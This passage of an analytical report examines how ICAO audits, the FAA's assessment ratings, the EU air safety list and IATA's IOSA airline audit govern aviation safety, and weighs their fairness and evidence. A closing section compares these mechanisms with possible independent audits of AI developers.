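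ICAO identified 11 concerns between 2022 and 2024, and states resolved five. At the end of 2024, nine were open, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight of the nine open concerns that Singh counted were about air navigation rather than airlines, which partly explains why ICAO tells travellers that a concern does not necessarily mean a country's airlines are unsafe. This advice is in slight tension with the definition of a concern, which refers to immediate risk, but both can be true. A runway approach that nobody has checked may be safe, but pilots have no good reason to assume it is.

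A safety concern can last for years when the cause is a weak national authority. ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, and the country met only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO published its concern that June, after the Thai authority failed to correct the shortcomings adequately, and did not lift it until October 2017.

ICAO can send a state a mandatory information request without waiting for an audit. A state that fails to answer fully and on time risks a finding or a Significant Safety Concern. ICAO used this procedure with Russia between April and June 2022, after Russian airlines had begun moving hundreds of leased foreign aircraft onto Russia's register.

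A government that learns of a possible concern can also avoid it by withdrawing the approval, for example by revoking an airline's certificate. This removes the immediate risk, so ICAO has no reason to issue a concern, but the authority is no more competent than before and may later certify another airline just as carelessly. ICAO's experts wanted closer monitoring of these states and help for them to build up their authorities.

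When ICAO publishes a concern about a country, it gives every member state the technical details to help each decide whether to keep admitting that country's aircraft.

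## How states shut out airlines from badly supervised countries

Few governments could afford to send inspectors around the world to check foreign aviation authorities. The United States and the European Union have the staff to make their own judgements, and airlines badly want to enter their markets. The United States assesses a country's aviation authority and, if it fails, stops the country's airlines from expanding their American business. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline from a country.

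### The American assessment programme

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The accident raised the question of who was checking foreign airlines that flew to the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation authority, decided to assess the national authorities that supervised them. It began with trial visits to 12 countries whose airlines wanted to serve the United States, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), and formally established its assessment programme in August 1992.

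The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a notice proposing changes to the programme, reports that two-thirds of the authorities the FAA first assessed were failing in their duties under the Chicago Convention. The FAA has published its ratings since September 1994, so a bad result embarrasses a government before the public as well as US officials.

An assessment usually takes a week in the country. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, an overview of the method, describes a team of a leader, inspectors for flight operations and maintenance, and a lawyer. They use a checklist based on the same eight critical elements as ICAO's audits, but they assess only crew licensing, flight operations and airworthiness, not airports, air traffic control or security. This narrower scope may explain why Ecuador had an open Significant Safety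 Concern at the end of 2024 and the FAA's top rating the following April, since nearly all the open concerns were about air navigation. The FAA can rate a country without a visit if it already has reliable information from another source.

The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it satisfies all eight elements and Category 2 if it fails any of them. Unlike in ICAO's overall score, good laws can't make up for a lack of trained inspectors.

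Many states do badly in ICAO's audits, but the FAA puts few in Category 2. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists just four of more than 80 entries in that category as of April 2025: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states that share an authority. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States or have American partners, or recently did, and these countries probably have better authorities than most. The FAA presumably also forgives some of the small omissions that lower a state's score in an ICAO audit.

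### What Category 2 forbids

A Category 2 rating, which people often describe as a ban, freezes the service of airlines that already fly to the United States. Under the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000), those airlines may continue at their current level while the FAA watches them more closely. They may not add flights or change their services. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, for example, the country's airlines could keep their existing American routes, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

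If none of a country's airlines flies to the United States when the FAA assesses the country, none may start, so Category 2 works as a ban for that country. The FAA used to put countries that failed the assessment in Category II if their airlines already flew to the United States and in Category III if they did not. That was the only difference, but people assumed that Category II countries had better oversight. The FAA merged the two categories in 2000.

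Airlines can get round both the freeze and the ban by hiring aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline, an arrangement known as a wet lease. An airline from a Category 2 country may offer new flights this way if the airline it hires is from the United States or a Category 1 country. The first airline sells the tickets and the hired airline operates the flights.

Category 2 also affects code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats under its own name and flight number on another airline's flight. According to the FAA's overview, existing code-shares are frozen at their current level, as flights are. In practice the FAA can be stricter. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, U.S. airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

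The FAA warns a country before downgrading it. Under its 2024 notice, inspectors brief the foreign authority before they finish, the FAA sends written findings, and the two sides hold a final discussion at least 15 days later. The FAA puts the country in Category 2 only if its authority still has not corrected the faults. If an airline is dangerous, though, the FAA can restrict its flights at once.

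In the same notice, the FAA proposed putting an asterisk beside a country's Category 1 rating whenever it told that country to expect a reassessment. Passengers would learn of a possible problem sooner, but the country's airlines might lose customers before the FAA had found anything wrong.

### The European list and the European permit

The European Union (EU) can stop flights that are already running. Under *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), the European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps a list of airlines that may not operate in the EU. It can add or remove an airline on its own initiative or at the request of a member state. It first submits draft changes to the EU Air Safety Committee, made up of experts from every member state, and cannot adopt them if a large enough majority of the committee opposes them. Member states then enforce the bans at their airports and in their airspace.

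In an emergency the Commission can ban an airline provisionally and take the case to the committee within ten working days. A single member state can also close its own territory to an airline immediately.

Before the latest update, the Commission let the airlines concerned see the documents, reply in writing and present their case in person, according to the regulation's preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026).

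The European Commission can ban an airline because spot checks on its parked aircraft reveal serious faults, because an accident suggests deeper problems, or because another country has banned it for good reason. If a country's aviation authority can't meet its international obligations, the Commission can ban all the country's airlines. This includes airlines the Commission has never heard of and so can't name, as it explains in the guide to its list of banned airlines. The Commission also lists airlines that don't fly to Europe, to warn Europeans who might board one elsewhere.

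The Commission can combine the two approaches as a country improves. It banned TAAG, Angola's national airline, in July 2007 and every other Angolan airline in November 2008. In July 2009 it began letting TAAG back in, under restrictions. All but two of Angola's airlines are still banned.

The Commission published its 48th update on 8 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), the EU now bans 154 airlines:

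- 126 come from 16 countries with inadequate national oversight.
- 22 are Russian, and the Commission cites serious safety deficiencies.
- Six are individual airlines from Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

Two other airlines, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, may fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft. More than four in five of the banned airlines are on the list because of the authority that supervises them, whether or not European inspectors found anything wrong with the airline itself.

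A foreign airline that isn't on the list still needs a safety authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before it can carry passengers or cargo commercially to the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. EASA adjusts its assessment to how much confidence it has in the airline and the country that supervises it. It reviews questionnaires and documents from airlines it trusts, and may call others to a meeting in Cologne or send a team to their headquarters. An airline that only flies over Europe doesn't need the authorisation, but a ban under the list also covers overflights.

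EASA looks only at safety. Member states still decide whether to grant the commercial right to fly a route, but they can't issue the permit until the airline has EASA's authorisation.

In December 2024, EASA refused Air Tanzania an authorisation because of safety concerns, and the European Commission put the airline on the EU air safety list for the same reasons, as reported in AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024). By June 2026 the ban covered all Tanzanian airlines. A banned airline can still apply to EASA for an assessment to prove that it has improved.

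### When the two disagree

The FAA judges the authority and treats all its airlines alike, while the EU can judge the airlines separately. Both use the same ICAO standards, but their conclusions differ more than one might expect. Bangladesh was in Category 2 in April 2025, but no Bangladeshi airline is on the EU's list. Venezuela was also in Category 2, and the EU bans only one of its airlines. Suriname had the FAA's top rating that April, but by June 2026 the EU had banned every airline that Suriname certifies. Suriname's oversight may have deteriorated in the 14 months between the two lists, or the FAA and the EU might have disagreed even if they had judged it at the same time.

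The American method is hard on a good airline with a bad regulator, because nothing the airline does can lift the freeze. The European method can exempt that airline, but this takes some pressure off the government to fix the regulator for everyone else. The airline most likely to earn an exemption is often the national carrier, which is also the one best placed to complain to ministers, and it has less reason to complain once it can fly to Europe again.

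### Thailand: two years for one warning, nine for the other

After ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and budget airlines had to cancel services they had already planned. ICAO published its Significant Safety Concern in June. In December the FAA put Thailand in Category 2, partly because the Thai aviation authority had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The EU also reviewed the authority that month but decided not to ban any Thai airline.

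In October 2015 the government had already replaced its Department of Civil Aviation, which ran airports as well as regulating airlines, with a separate regulator. The new regulator then examined the airlines that flew abroad and issued them new certificates. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, 28 months after publishing it. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

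The American downgrade stopped no existing flights, because Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States a few weeks earlier. But Thai airlines could no longer resume service there or have an American partner sell seats on their flights. The restrictions in Japan and South Korea hurt Thai airlines sooner, because they blocked growth in two of the markets the airlines most wanted.

That difference may help explain the timing. Thailand dealt with ICAO's concern while neighbours were turning away its airlines, and took four times as long over a rating that affected no existing flights. But the pandemic also intervened, and the FAA may have asked for more than ICAO did, so the comparison is only suggestive.

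### Mexico: 28 months with a neighbour's market at stake

Mexican airlines depend far more on the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, after finding that its aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards, and returned it to Category 1 in September 2023, nearly 28 months later by AirInsight's count.

The FAA helped its Mexican counterpart recover by providing expertise under technical assistance agreements and sending safety specialists to Mexico several times, according to the agency's statement in Mexico News Daily's *US restores Mexico’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. Mexico also had to change its law, and the Mexican Congress did so in the spring of 2023. IATA, the airlines' trade association, credited the transport ministry, the aviation authority and Congress with the result, according to Aviación al Día (2023).

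Mexican airlines kept flying to the United States throughout, but they couldn't add routes while travel was recovering from the pandemic, although American airlines could. Mexican airlines also lost the passengers whom American partners had been sending them. Delta, for instance, could no longer sell seats on Aeroméxico's flights under its own code. Any total for these losses would be a guess, because most of them come from flights that were never operated.

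Mexico had already spent four months in Category 2 in 2010. It corrected its faults, but the improvement did not last.

Countries have taken even longer to get off the European list. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted only seven over the next decade, and removed the rest from its list in 2018, according to International Airport Review's *European Commission removes all airlines from Indonesia from EU Air Safety List*. Kyrgyzstan needed 20 years. It rewrote its aviation law, and its authority fully reviewed every certified airline between December 2025 and February 2026. The Times of Central Asia reported that European inspectors still found weaknesses in recurrent training and document control, so a country can get off the list without fixing every problem.

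### Are these decisions fair?

The countries that shut airlines out are also home to those airlines' competitors. While Mexico was rated Category 2, its airlines could not add flights to the United States, but American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. The African Airlines Association complained in 2010 that the EU list mainly benefited European airlines, and argued that ICAO should publish any such list instead. Of the 16 countries whose airlines the EU now bans for poor oversight, 12 are in Africa.

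The charge of commercial motives is plausible but hard to prove. Restrictions cost American and European companies money too, as they did Delta in Mexico, although an American airline with no Mexican partner could only gain. The number of African countries on the EU list is weak evidence of bias, because ICAO's audits also find poor oversight in western and central Africa. Two countries on the list, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had open Significant Safety Concerns at the end of 2024.

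Politics looks like a better explanation for Russia's downgrade in 2022. The United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, so the new rating changed nothing in practice. The FAA gave no specific reasons beyond a failure to meet ICAO standards, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. Russia had given grounds for concern, including by re-registering leased foreign aircraft. But a government that wants others to believe its safety ratings would do well to publish its reasons, especially when rating an adversary.

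Elsewhere, the FAA's ratings don't follow American foreign policy very closely. The agency kept Israel, one of the closest American allies, in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012 (Claims Journal, 2012). China was in Category 1 in April 2025, while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other.

The FAA's main defence is that it tests countries against ICAO's standards and not its own regulations, as it said when it downgraded Costa Rica (The Tico Times, 2019). This answers the complaint that the United States is imposing its own rules on other countries, but not the question of who should decide whether a country meets ICAO's standards. A government that disagrees with the FAA's assessment can argue its case in the final discussion, but the FAA makes the decision.

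The EU can point to its hearings and to the committee, whose members unanimously supported the June 2026 update. The Commission also cites a survey in which 75 per cent of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence, but the survey did not cover the people the list affects, such as airline owners in Tanzania. The EU also treats its own airlines differently. When inspectors find faults at a European airline, its national government corrects them and informs the committee. EASA inspects those governments' authorities, which gives the EU some basis for trusting them, though an African airline might want the same treatment.

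The complaint about poor states is the hardest to answer because they struggle to pay for enough inspectors, and sharing an aviation authority doesn't always solve the problem. The six Eastern Caribbean states that share one were all in Category 2 in 2025.

A country can also keep a bad rating after the evidence for it is out of date. If its airlines never start flying to the United States, the FAA has little contact with the country's aviation authority and little reason to reassess it. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that leaving such countries in Category 2 could be perceived as "unfairly penalizing" them. It proposed to drop inactive countries from its ratings after two years instead of four, though they would still need a new assessment before their airlines could fly to the United States.

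The FAA and the EU offer technical help, which weakens the charge that they merely want to keep competitors out. An authority's lack of money still doesn't justify letting its airlines in, because passengers on a badly maintained aircraft are in the same danger whether the authority is poor or careless. The unfairness is mostly that some authorities have so little money and expertise, and a ban doesn't change that unless the government responds by finding more.

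### Why a few large markets are enough

The FAA didn't need ICAO's approval to downgrade Thailand or Mexico, and other governments could not have outvoted it. Each state controls entry to its own airspace. The standard US air transport agreement also lets either government restrict or withdraw permission for the other country's airlines to fly if that country's government fails to correct safety problems within a reasonable time. In urgent cases, a government may take either step before any talks.

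ICAO's own penalties have gone largely unused because governments don't like to vote against a neighbour or an ally, and a state facing a vote has time to look for supporters. A collective vote on a country's AI oversight would have the same problem. If states can decide alone, one determined government can act even if most others would rather not.

That decision matters more to an airline when the market is large. An airline refused by a small country loses one destination, but one that fails to get EASA's authorisation can't land commercially in any of the 31 countries it covers. Other governments may also act on the refusal. The EU counts a well-founded ban by another country as evidence against an airline, and the FAA may draw on ICAO's and European findings when it rates an authority. Governments that can't afford their own inspectors can read the EU and FAA lists for free.

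The EU list also affects business outside Europe. Only 8 per cent of Europeans surveyed in 2026 said they would still book a listed airline, but since only 12 per cent check the list before flying, many would presumably book one without realising. European law partly addresses this by requiring whoever sells a journey that starts in the EU to tell the passenger which airline will operate each flight. If the EU bans that airline after the booking, the passenger may be entitled to a refund or another route, even for a connecting flight between two airports outside Europe. Tour operators therefore have a reason to avoid listed airlines even in places where European officials could not stop the aircraft.

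This pressure works only if airlines want access to large markets. Mexico's airlines relied on American routes every day, and their government fixed the problems at its aviation authority in just over two years. An airline that flies only within its own country, or to neighbours that don't check how well it is supervised, can stay on the European list for decades and still sell tickets.

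## The airline industry's own safety audit

Under a code-share, an airline's passengers travel on a partner's aircraft, which the airline doesn't control. A government rating of the partner's home authority is only a rough guide to the partner's own safety, so airlines sent their own inspectors to each partner. An airline with several partners was inspected by each of them, often for the same things.

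The number of audits grows quickly as more airlines inspect each other. Ten airlines that all sell seats on each other's flights would carry out 90 audits if each inspected the other nine, but only ten if they accepted one shared audit of each airline.

In September 2003, the International Air Transport Association (IATA) launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), a shared audit that, unlike ICAO's, examines the airline itself. *What the future holds for IOSA* (2023), by the insurance broker Gallagher, describes it as originally a way for code-share partners to monitor each other's compliance with safety standards, including ICAO's. By IATA's count, the programme has saved airlines more than 6,400 redundant audits.

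### From the first audit to the registry

IOSA auditors work from a manual of 916 standards, according to a June fact sheet from IATA (2026). The standards cover eight areas, including flight operations, maintenance, cargo and security. IATA draws them mainly from ICAO's annexes and its own publications, but also from American and European regulations. Where a standard draws on both American and European rules, IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024) requires it to reflect the less strict of the two. An airline can therefore pass the audit without meeting every FAA or EASA requirement.

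For most of the programme's life, outside companies accredited by IATA carried out the audits. IATA decided to phase these companies out by the end of 2024 and engage auditors itself. The airline now signs a contract with IATA and pays it the full cost. IATA chooses the team, but an airline that gives 90 days' notice can ask it to replace one auditor without saying why.

An audit normally takes at least 30 auditor-days, the equivalent of six people working for five days. It must take place while the airline is operating flights, and the on-site part must be done at the airline's headquarters or main operating base. Auditors read records, interview managers and ordinary staff, and watch crews at work. Anyone who observes from the cockpit must have spent at least a year as a captain.

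For each standard, the auditors check that the airline has written the procedure down and that its staff follow it. They record a finding if the airline falls short of a standard and an observation if it falls short of a recommended practice. The airline must correct findings but does not have to act on observations.

The airline has 45 days to agree a plan for correcting the audit's findings, including an analysis of their causes. A new applicant has up to 12 months from the end of the visit to correct every finding, and IATA must verify the corrections before it adds the airline to the registry. An airline can therefore pass with any number of findings if it corrects them all. IATA discourages airlines from treating an audit with no findings as the mark of success.

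Registration lasts 24 months. Anyone can see which airlines are on the registry and whether IATA has attached a note to an entry, for example because it has suspended the airline. The audit report belongs to the airline, which decides who may read it. Partners must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and if they rely on the report, they bear the same responsibility as if they had done the audit themselves.

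Between audits, an airline has 30 days to tell IATA about an accident, a restriction on its operating certificate or serious financial trouble. IATA can then order another audit at the airline's expense, suspend the airline or remove it from the registry.

To renew its registration, an airline must pass a new audit and correct the findings before the current registration expires. In a few cases, IATA accepts a temporary fix for up to 180 days and notes this on the registry.

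### Fewer questions, more faults

Until recently, auditors checked every applicable standard at every renewal. In 2022 IATA began moving to what it calls risk-based audits, partly because regulators wanted to get beyond what IATA (2022) called "box ticking". IATA now ranks each standard as high, medium or low priority, first for the whole industry and then for the particular airline. Auditors spend more time on the important standards and check the others less often. IATA doesn't tell airlines the rankings, so they can't easily prepare only for the standards that matter most.

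The auditors check that an airline's safety systems exist and also judge how well they work. But IATA's *Risk-based IOSA FAQs* (2023) confirm that an airline can score poorly on effectiveness and still pass, as long as it meets the standards.

IATA carried out 229 risk-based audits in 2025. On average they found twice as many failures as the older audits did, although the auditors checked fewer standards. After the first trials, IATA suggested that the extra findings came from better methods and did not necessarily mean that airlines were worse. That is probably right, but it means that the older audits missed many faults, and that airlines stayed on the registry for years with those faults unrecorded.

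### What an airline loses by leaving

An airline that leaves the registry can keep flying, because its operating certificate comes from its government. But it loses its IATA membership, which has required registration since 2006. The three global airline alliances also require registration, according to IATA (2023), and many airlines rely on it as their main check on code-share partners. Some 94 of the 449 airlines on the registry in May 2026 were not IATA members, so they presumably considered registration worth paying for even without membership.

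Some regulators use the results too. The FAA uses them when it approves foreign airlines as code-share partners of American ones, and China's aviation authority has a similar arrangement. EASA uses them when deciding whether to authorise foreign airlines to fly to Europe. IATA has also signed memorandums with 31 authorities. These acknowledge the programme's benefits, which is a weaker commitment than using the results.

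A regulator that wants an airline's audit report from IATA has to give a reason and get the airline's permission. An airline asking EASA for access to Europe can hardly refuse, but one that wants nothing from a regulator can keep its report private unless its own country's law requires disclosure.

### Why the accident gap does not measure the audit

IATA (2026) announced in March that airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives rates of 0.92 and 2.40 for the five years to 2025. IATA's fact sheet cites figures like these as proof that the audit improves safety. Registered airlines do have lower accident rates, but the audit may not be the main reason.

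An airline that can pay for the audit and correct every fault the audit finds can probably also afford newer aircraft and better training. Airlines in financial trouble tend to have more accidents. Registered airlines may also come disproportionately from countries with competent authorities, whose inspectors would have caught many of the same faults. The registry also excludes airlines that can't correct their faults and may remove those that let their standards slip, after which any accidents they have are counted in the unregistered group.

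The two groups also fly different aircraft. Turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, while jets had 1.03. IATA says that unregistered airlines mainly operate turboprops, which would explain much of the gap, but its own numbers don't bear this out:

- All airlines together had 15 turboprop accidents, which at 4.08 per million means about 3.7 million turboprop flights.
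- Unregistered airlines had 21 accidents, which at 2.55 per million means about 8.2 million flights.

Even if unregistered airlines had made every turboprop flight in the world, turboprops would account for less than half of their flights.

Turboprops had higher accident rates than jets, but for both types, IATA's members, which must be on the registry if they are eligible, had lower rates than airlines as a whole. Members had 0.70 accidents per million jet flights, against 1.03 for all airlines, and 1.08 per million turboprop flights, against 4.08 for all airlines.

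Comparing airlines from the same region controls very roughly for differences in the quality of their national regulators. In Africa, IATA members had 1.60 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 22.62 for other airlines, but those rates are based on only seven accidents. In the Asia-Pacific region, members had a higher rate than other airlines, 1.08 versus 0.50.

A better test would compare registered airlines with unregistered ones that fly similar aircraft under the same authority, or follow airlines from before their first audit to some years after it. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study. Correcting hundreds of airlines' faults probably did some good, but there is no sound basis for saying how much of the gap it explains.

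Of the 51 accidents in 2025, 43 killed nobody, and the most common type was a tail strike, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway. The figures for deaths vary much more from year to year. IATA calculates fatality risk by adding up the share of people on board who die in each accident, so a crash that kills everyone counts as one and a crash that kills half counts as a half. For unregistered airlines, this risk per million flights was 0.00 in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. For all airlines it was 0.06 in 2024, so nearly all of that year's risk was at registered airlines.

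Registered airlines also have serious accidents. In 2025 they made about four-fifths of flights and had 30 of the 51 accidents. The worst was the crash of Air India flight 171, which accounted for 241 of the year's 394 deaths on board airliners. Air India belongs to IATA, so it had to be on the registry. An audit every two years can't rule out a fault in an aircraft or a mistake by its crew, so registration doesn't guarantee that a particular flight will be safe, and the crash doesn't show that the auditors missed anything.

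### An association that audits its own members

IATA writes the standards, trains and selects the auditors, collects the fees and decides which airlines stay on the registry. About four-fifths of the registered airlines are IATA members. If IATA removes one of them, it loses a member as well as an audit customer.

IATA's *IOSA FAQs* (2022) deny that this is a conflict of interest, on the grounds that IATA uses independent auditors who follow conflict-of-interest rules. The rules sensibly bar auditors from examining an airline if they have a financial interest in it, if a close relative is affiliated with it, or if they have advised it in the past two years on matters the audit covers. But the rules don't address IATA's own interest in keeping its members.

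Outsiders can't easily check whether that interest affects the results, because the reports are confidential. IATA also runs the separate quality-assurance programme for IOSA. An airline that disputes its removal stays on the registry until the dispute procedure, which can include arbitration, has finished. During that time, IATA adds a note to the airline's entry.

The airlines that pay for the audits also rely on them when choosing partners, and an airline that puts its passengers on a partner's aircraft doesn't want a lenient report on that partner. Since IATA is now the only auditor, an airline can't shop around for an easier one. This probably keeps the audits reasonably honest where airlines depend on each other, but it protects passengers less on an airline that has no partners.

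### An equivalent for AI companies

IOSA examines how an airline runs its flights and leaves aircraft design to the authority that certified the aircraft. An AI version would examine the company behind a model as well as the model's test results. Auditors could ask who has the power to stop a release and look for records of anyone trying to stop one. They could watch staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, check who can copy its weights, and follow a few incidents from the first report to the fix.

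IOSA requires airlines to write down their procedures and follow them, and the same requirement would suit the AI industry well. Several leading AI developers have published detailed safety policies, but outsiders can rarely see whether staff follow them.

AI companies have already tried something like the mutual inspections that airlines used before IOSA. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. The tests covered the behaviour of models that were already public, but not how either company decides to release a model or protects its weights.

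*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes something closer to IOSA, with independent auditors examining a developer's safety and security practices using non-public information. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now leads a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow, and the highest would be rigorous enough for governments to rely on in an international agreement.

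Airlines wanted a shared audit because it spared them the cost of inspecting every partner. Cloud companies that offer other developers' AI models, and banks or hospitals that build services on those models, might want one for the same reason. The leading developers have less need to audit each other, since they mostly compete and seldom sell each other's products.

The small number of frontier developers would also make it harder to keep audits independent. IATA can remove one airline from a registry of 449 without much harm to itself. An association of perhaps a dozen AI companies would lose much of its income and seriously weaken its claim to represent the industry if it expelled one of the biggest. Many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or may hope to.

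A state regulator could still use such an audit to decide which companies need a closer look, as EASA does with IOSA. It would need a legal right to read the full report, because under rules like IATA's the company could often refuse to share it. It would also need inspectors able to check the auditors' work and the power to stop a release, since no trade association can stop a company that is willing to give up its membership.

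An industry audit also could do little about companies that never apply. Airlines outside IATA's registry made about 8.2 million flights in 2025, but they still needed operating certificates from their governments. An AI developer that stayed out of a voluntary scheme in a country with no AI regulator might face no inspection.

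## How well the aviation system works and where it fails

Flying has become much safer over the past half-century. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide average risk of death each time a passenger boarded an airliner was one in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. It fell to one in 1.3 million from 1988 to 1997, and to one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022.

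The latest annual figures are harder to interpret. ICAO counted 85 accidents on 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, compared with 95 accidents and a rate of 2.6 in 2024. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The crash of Air India flight 171 accounted for 260 of the deaths, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026). With so few fatal accidents, a single crash can raise the annual death toll even when accidents fall. The number of accidents in 2025 was also still higher than in 2023, when there were about 66, because accidents rose by 44 per cent in 2024.

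IATA recorded 51 accidents in 2025, far fewer than ICAO, but eight of them were fatal, twice as many as ICAO recorded. ICAO counts accidents that cause serious injuries, such as turbulence breaking a passenger's leg, even if the aircraft is intact. IATA counts only accidents that destroy or badly damage an aircraft. IATA probably recorded more fatal accidents because it includes charter flights, while ICAO's annual figures cover only scheduled ones. The two also give different death tolls for flight 171. IATA's figure is 241 because it excludes the 19 people who died on the ground.

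IATA's figures also suggest that progress has stalled. The accident rate was 1.13 per million flights in 2019, down from an average of 1.56 over the previous five years, but it was about 1.3 in 2025.

### How much of the improvement comes from oversight?

ICAO's main evidence that its audits work is a comparison between the actual number of fatal accidents and the number projected if safety had stopped improving in 1999. In its report on the audits of 2022 to 2024, ICAO took the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 and applied it to the traffic of other years up to 2024. If that rate were, for illustration, one fatal accident per million flights, a year with 38 million flights would have 38 fatal accidents. The projected number rises as traffic grows while the actual number falls, and ICAO credits its audits with part of the difference.

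The projection assumes no progress after 1999, even though it uses the safest year. Safety had been improving for decades before ICAO began its audits. On Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk per boarding fell by a factor of 3.7 in the 20 years from the middle of 1968–1977 to the middle of 1988–1997. At that pace, it would have reached about one in 8 million by 2018–2022. The actual risk was one in 13.7 million, so the improvement sped up, but most of it fits the earlier trend.

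Oversight and better equipment both contributed to the rest. In the late 1990s, for example, airlines began to install systems that compare an aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and warn the crew if they are about to fly into a mountain. ICAO acknowledges the role of technology. ICAO's first audits reached nearly every state within about five years, so researchers had almost no unaudited states to use as a comparison.

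Repeat audits give some idea of whether the authorities themselves improve. ICAO compared 89 audits from 2014 to 2024 with the previous audit of the same state. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. Overall, scores rose by an average of 4.94 points, which ICAO takes as a sign that its programme works. This is encouraging, but a state that falls from 70 per cent to 55 passes over a fifth fewer questions than before. Some of the movement may be chance, since a state that does unusually badly in one audit will tend to do better in the next.

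Whole regions can also get worse. In North and Central America and the Caribbean, the average score for resolving safety issues fell from 64 to under 57 per cent between 2014 and 2024. In eastern and southern Africa it rose from 24 to almost 38 per cent, a large improvement that still left most of the questions unsatisfied.

Some evidence links these scores to accidents. An ICAO analysis described in AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, found higher accident rates in regions with weaker licensing, surveillance and correction of faults. A few years later, ICAO again found that audit scores correlated with accident rates, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. As with IATA's registry, though, wealth may explain much of the correlation, since rich countries tend to have newer aircraft as well as better-funded authorities.

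A more convincing study would follow countries whose scores changed and check whether their accident rates changed afterwards. There are between four and ten fatal accidents a year worldwide, so the study would have to rely on lesser accidents and near misses, which many states investigate poorly. Accident investigation had the lowest average score of any audit area in 2024, at 56.1 per cent. ICAO has since tightened its rules so that investigators must get immediate access to all evidence, but the change applies only from November 2028, according to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*.

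### What exclusion costs a country

Researchers have had more success measuring how exclusion affects traffic. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, studied six countries that the FAA had downgraded: Ghana, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in passenger numbers during each downgrade with the change in 12 other countries. They had 445 observations from 1994 to 2018. After allowing for world income, prices and exchange rates, they estimated that a downgrade reduced passenger numbers by 22.7 per cent.

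That estimate is shaky. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 42 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. The comparison group includes the United States, China and Germany, whose traffic might have grown at a different pace from Ghana's anyway. The effect is also surprisingly large. Category 2 stops an airline from expanding on American routes, and it is hard to see how that alone could reduce India's or Thailand's total passenger numbers by more than a fifth.

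The FAA downgraded Malaysia in November 2019, and Sarmidi and colleagues used their estimate of lost passengers to simulate the economic damage. They put the loss at 722.5 million ringgit, or 0.06 per cent of Malaysia's GDP, and about 2,540 jobs. These figures are too high if the passenger estimate is too high.

Sarmidi and colleagues also summarise a study of the Philippines by Manuela and de Vera (2015), which found that the FAA's downgrade had little effect on the country's aviation. The European ban that followed in 2010 did more harm, reducing the number of tourists, how long they stayed and how much they spent. Manuela and de Vera put the loss at about $450 million a year between 2008 and 2012, or 16 per cent of tourism receipts. No Philippine airline was flying to Europe at the time, so the ban must have reduced tourism mainly by frightening travellers and tour operators.

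Both studies measure financial effects rather than safety. In 2010 the European Commission adopted a report that called the EU list "an efficient dissuasive measure", according to AeroSafety World (2010), but the Commission was judging its own policy. Mexico's recovery is better evidence that exclusion can improve oversight, but it doesn't show how many accidents the better oversight prevents.

### The comparison between 1944 and 2019

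Trager and colleagues argue that aviation's success makes a similar regime for AI more plausible. They point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite a "many thousandfold" increase in passengers.

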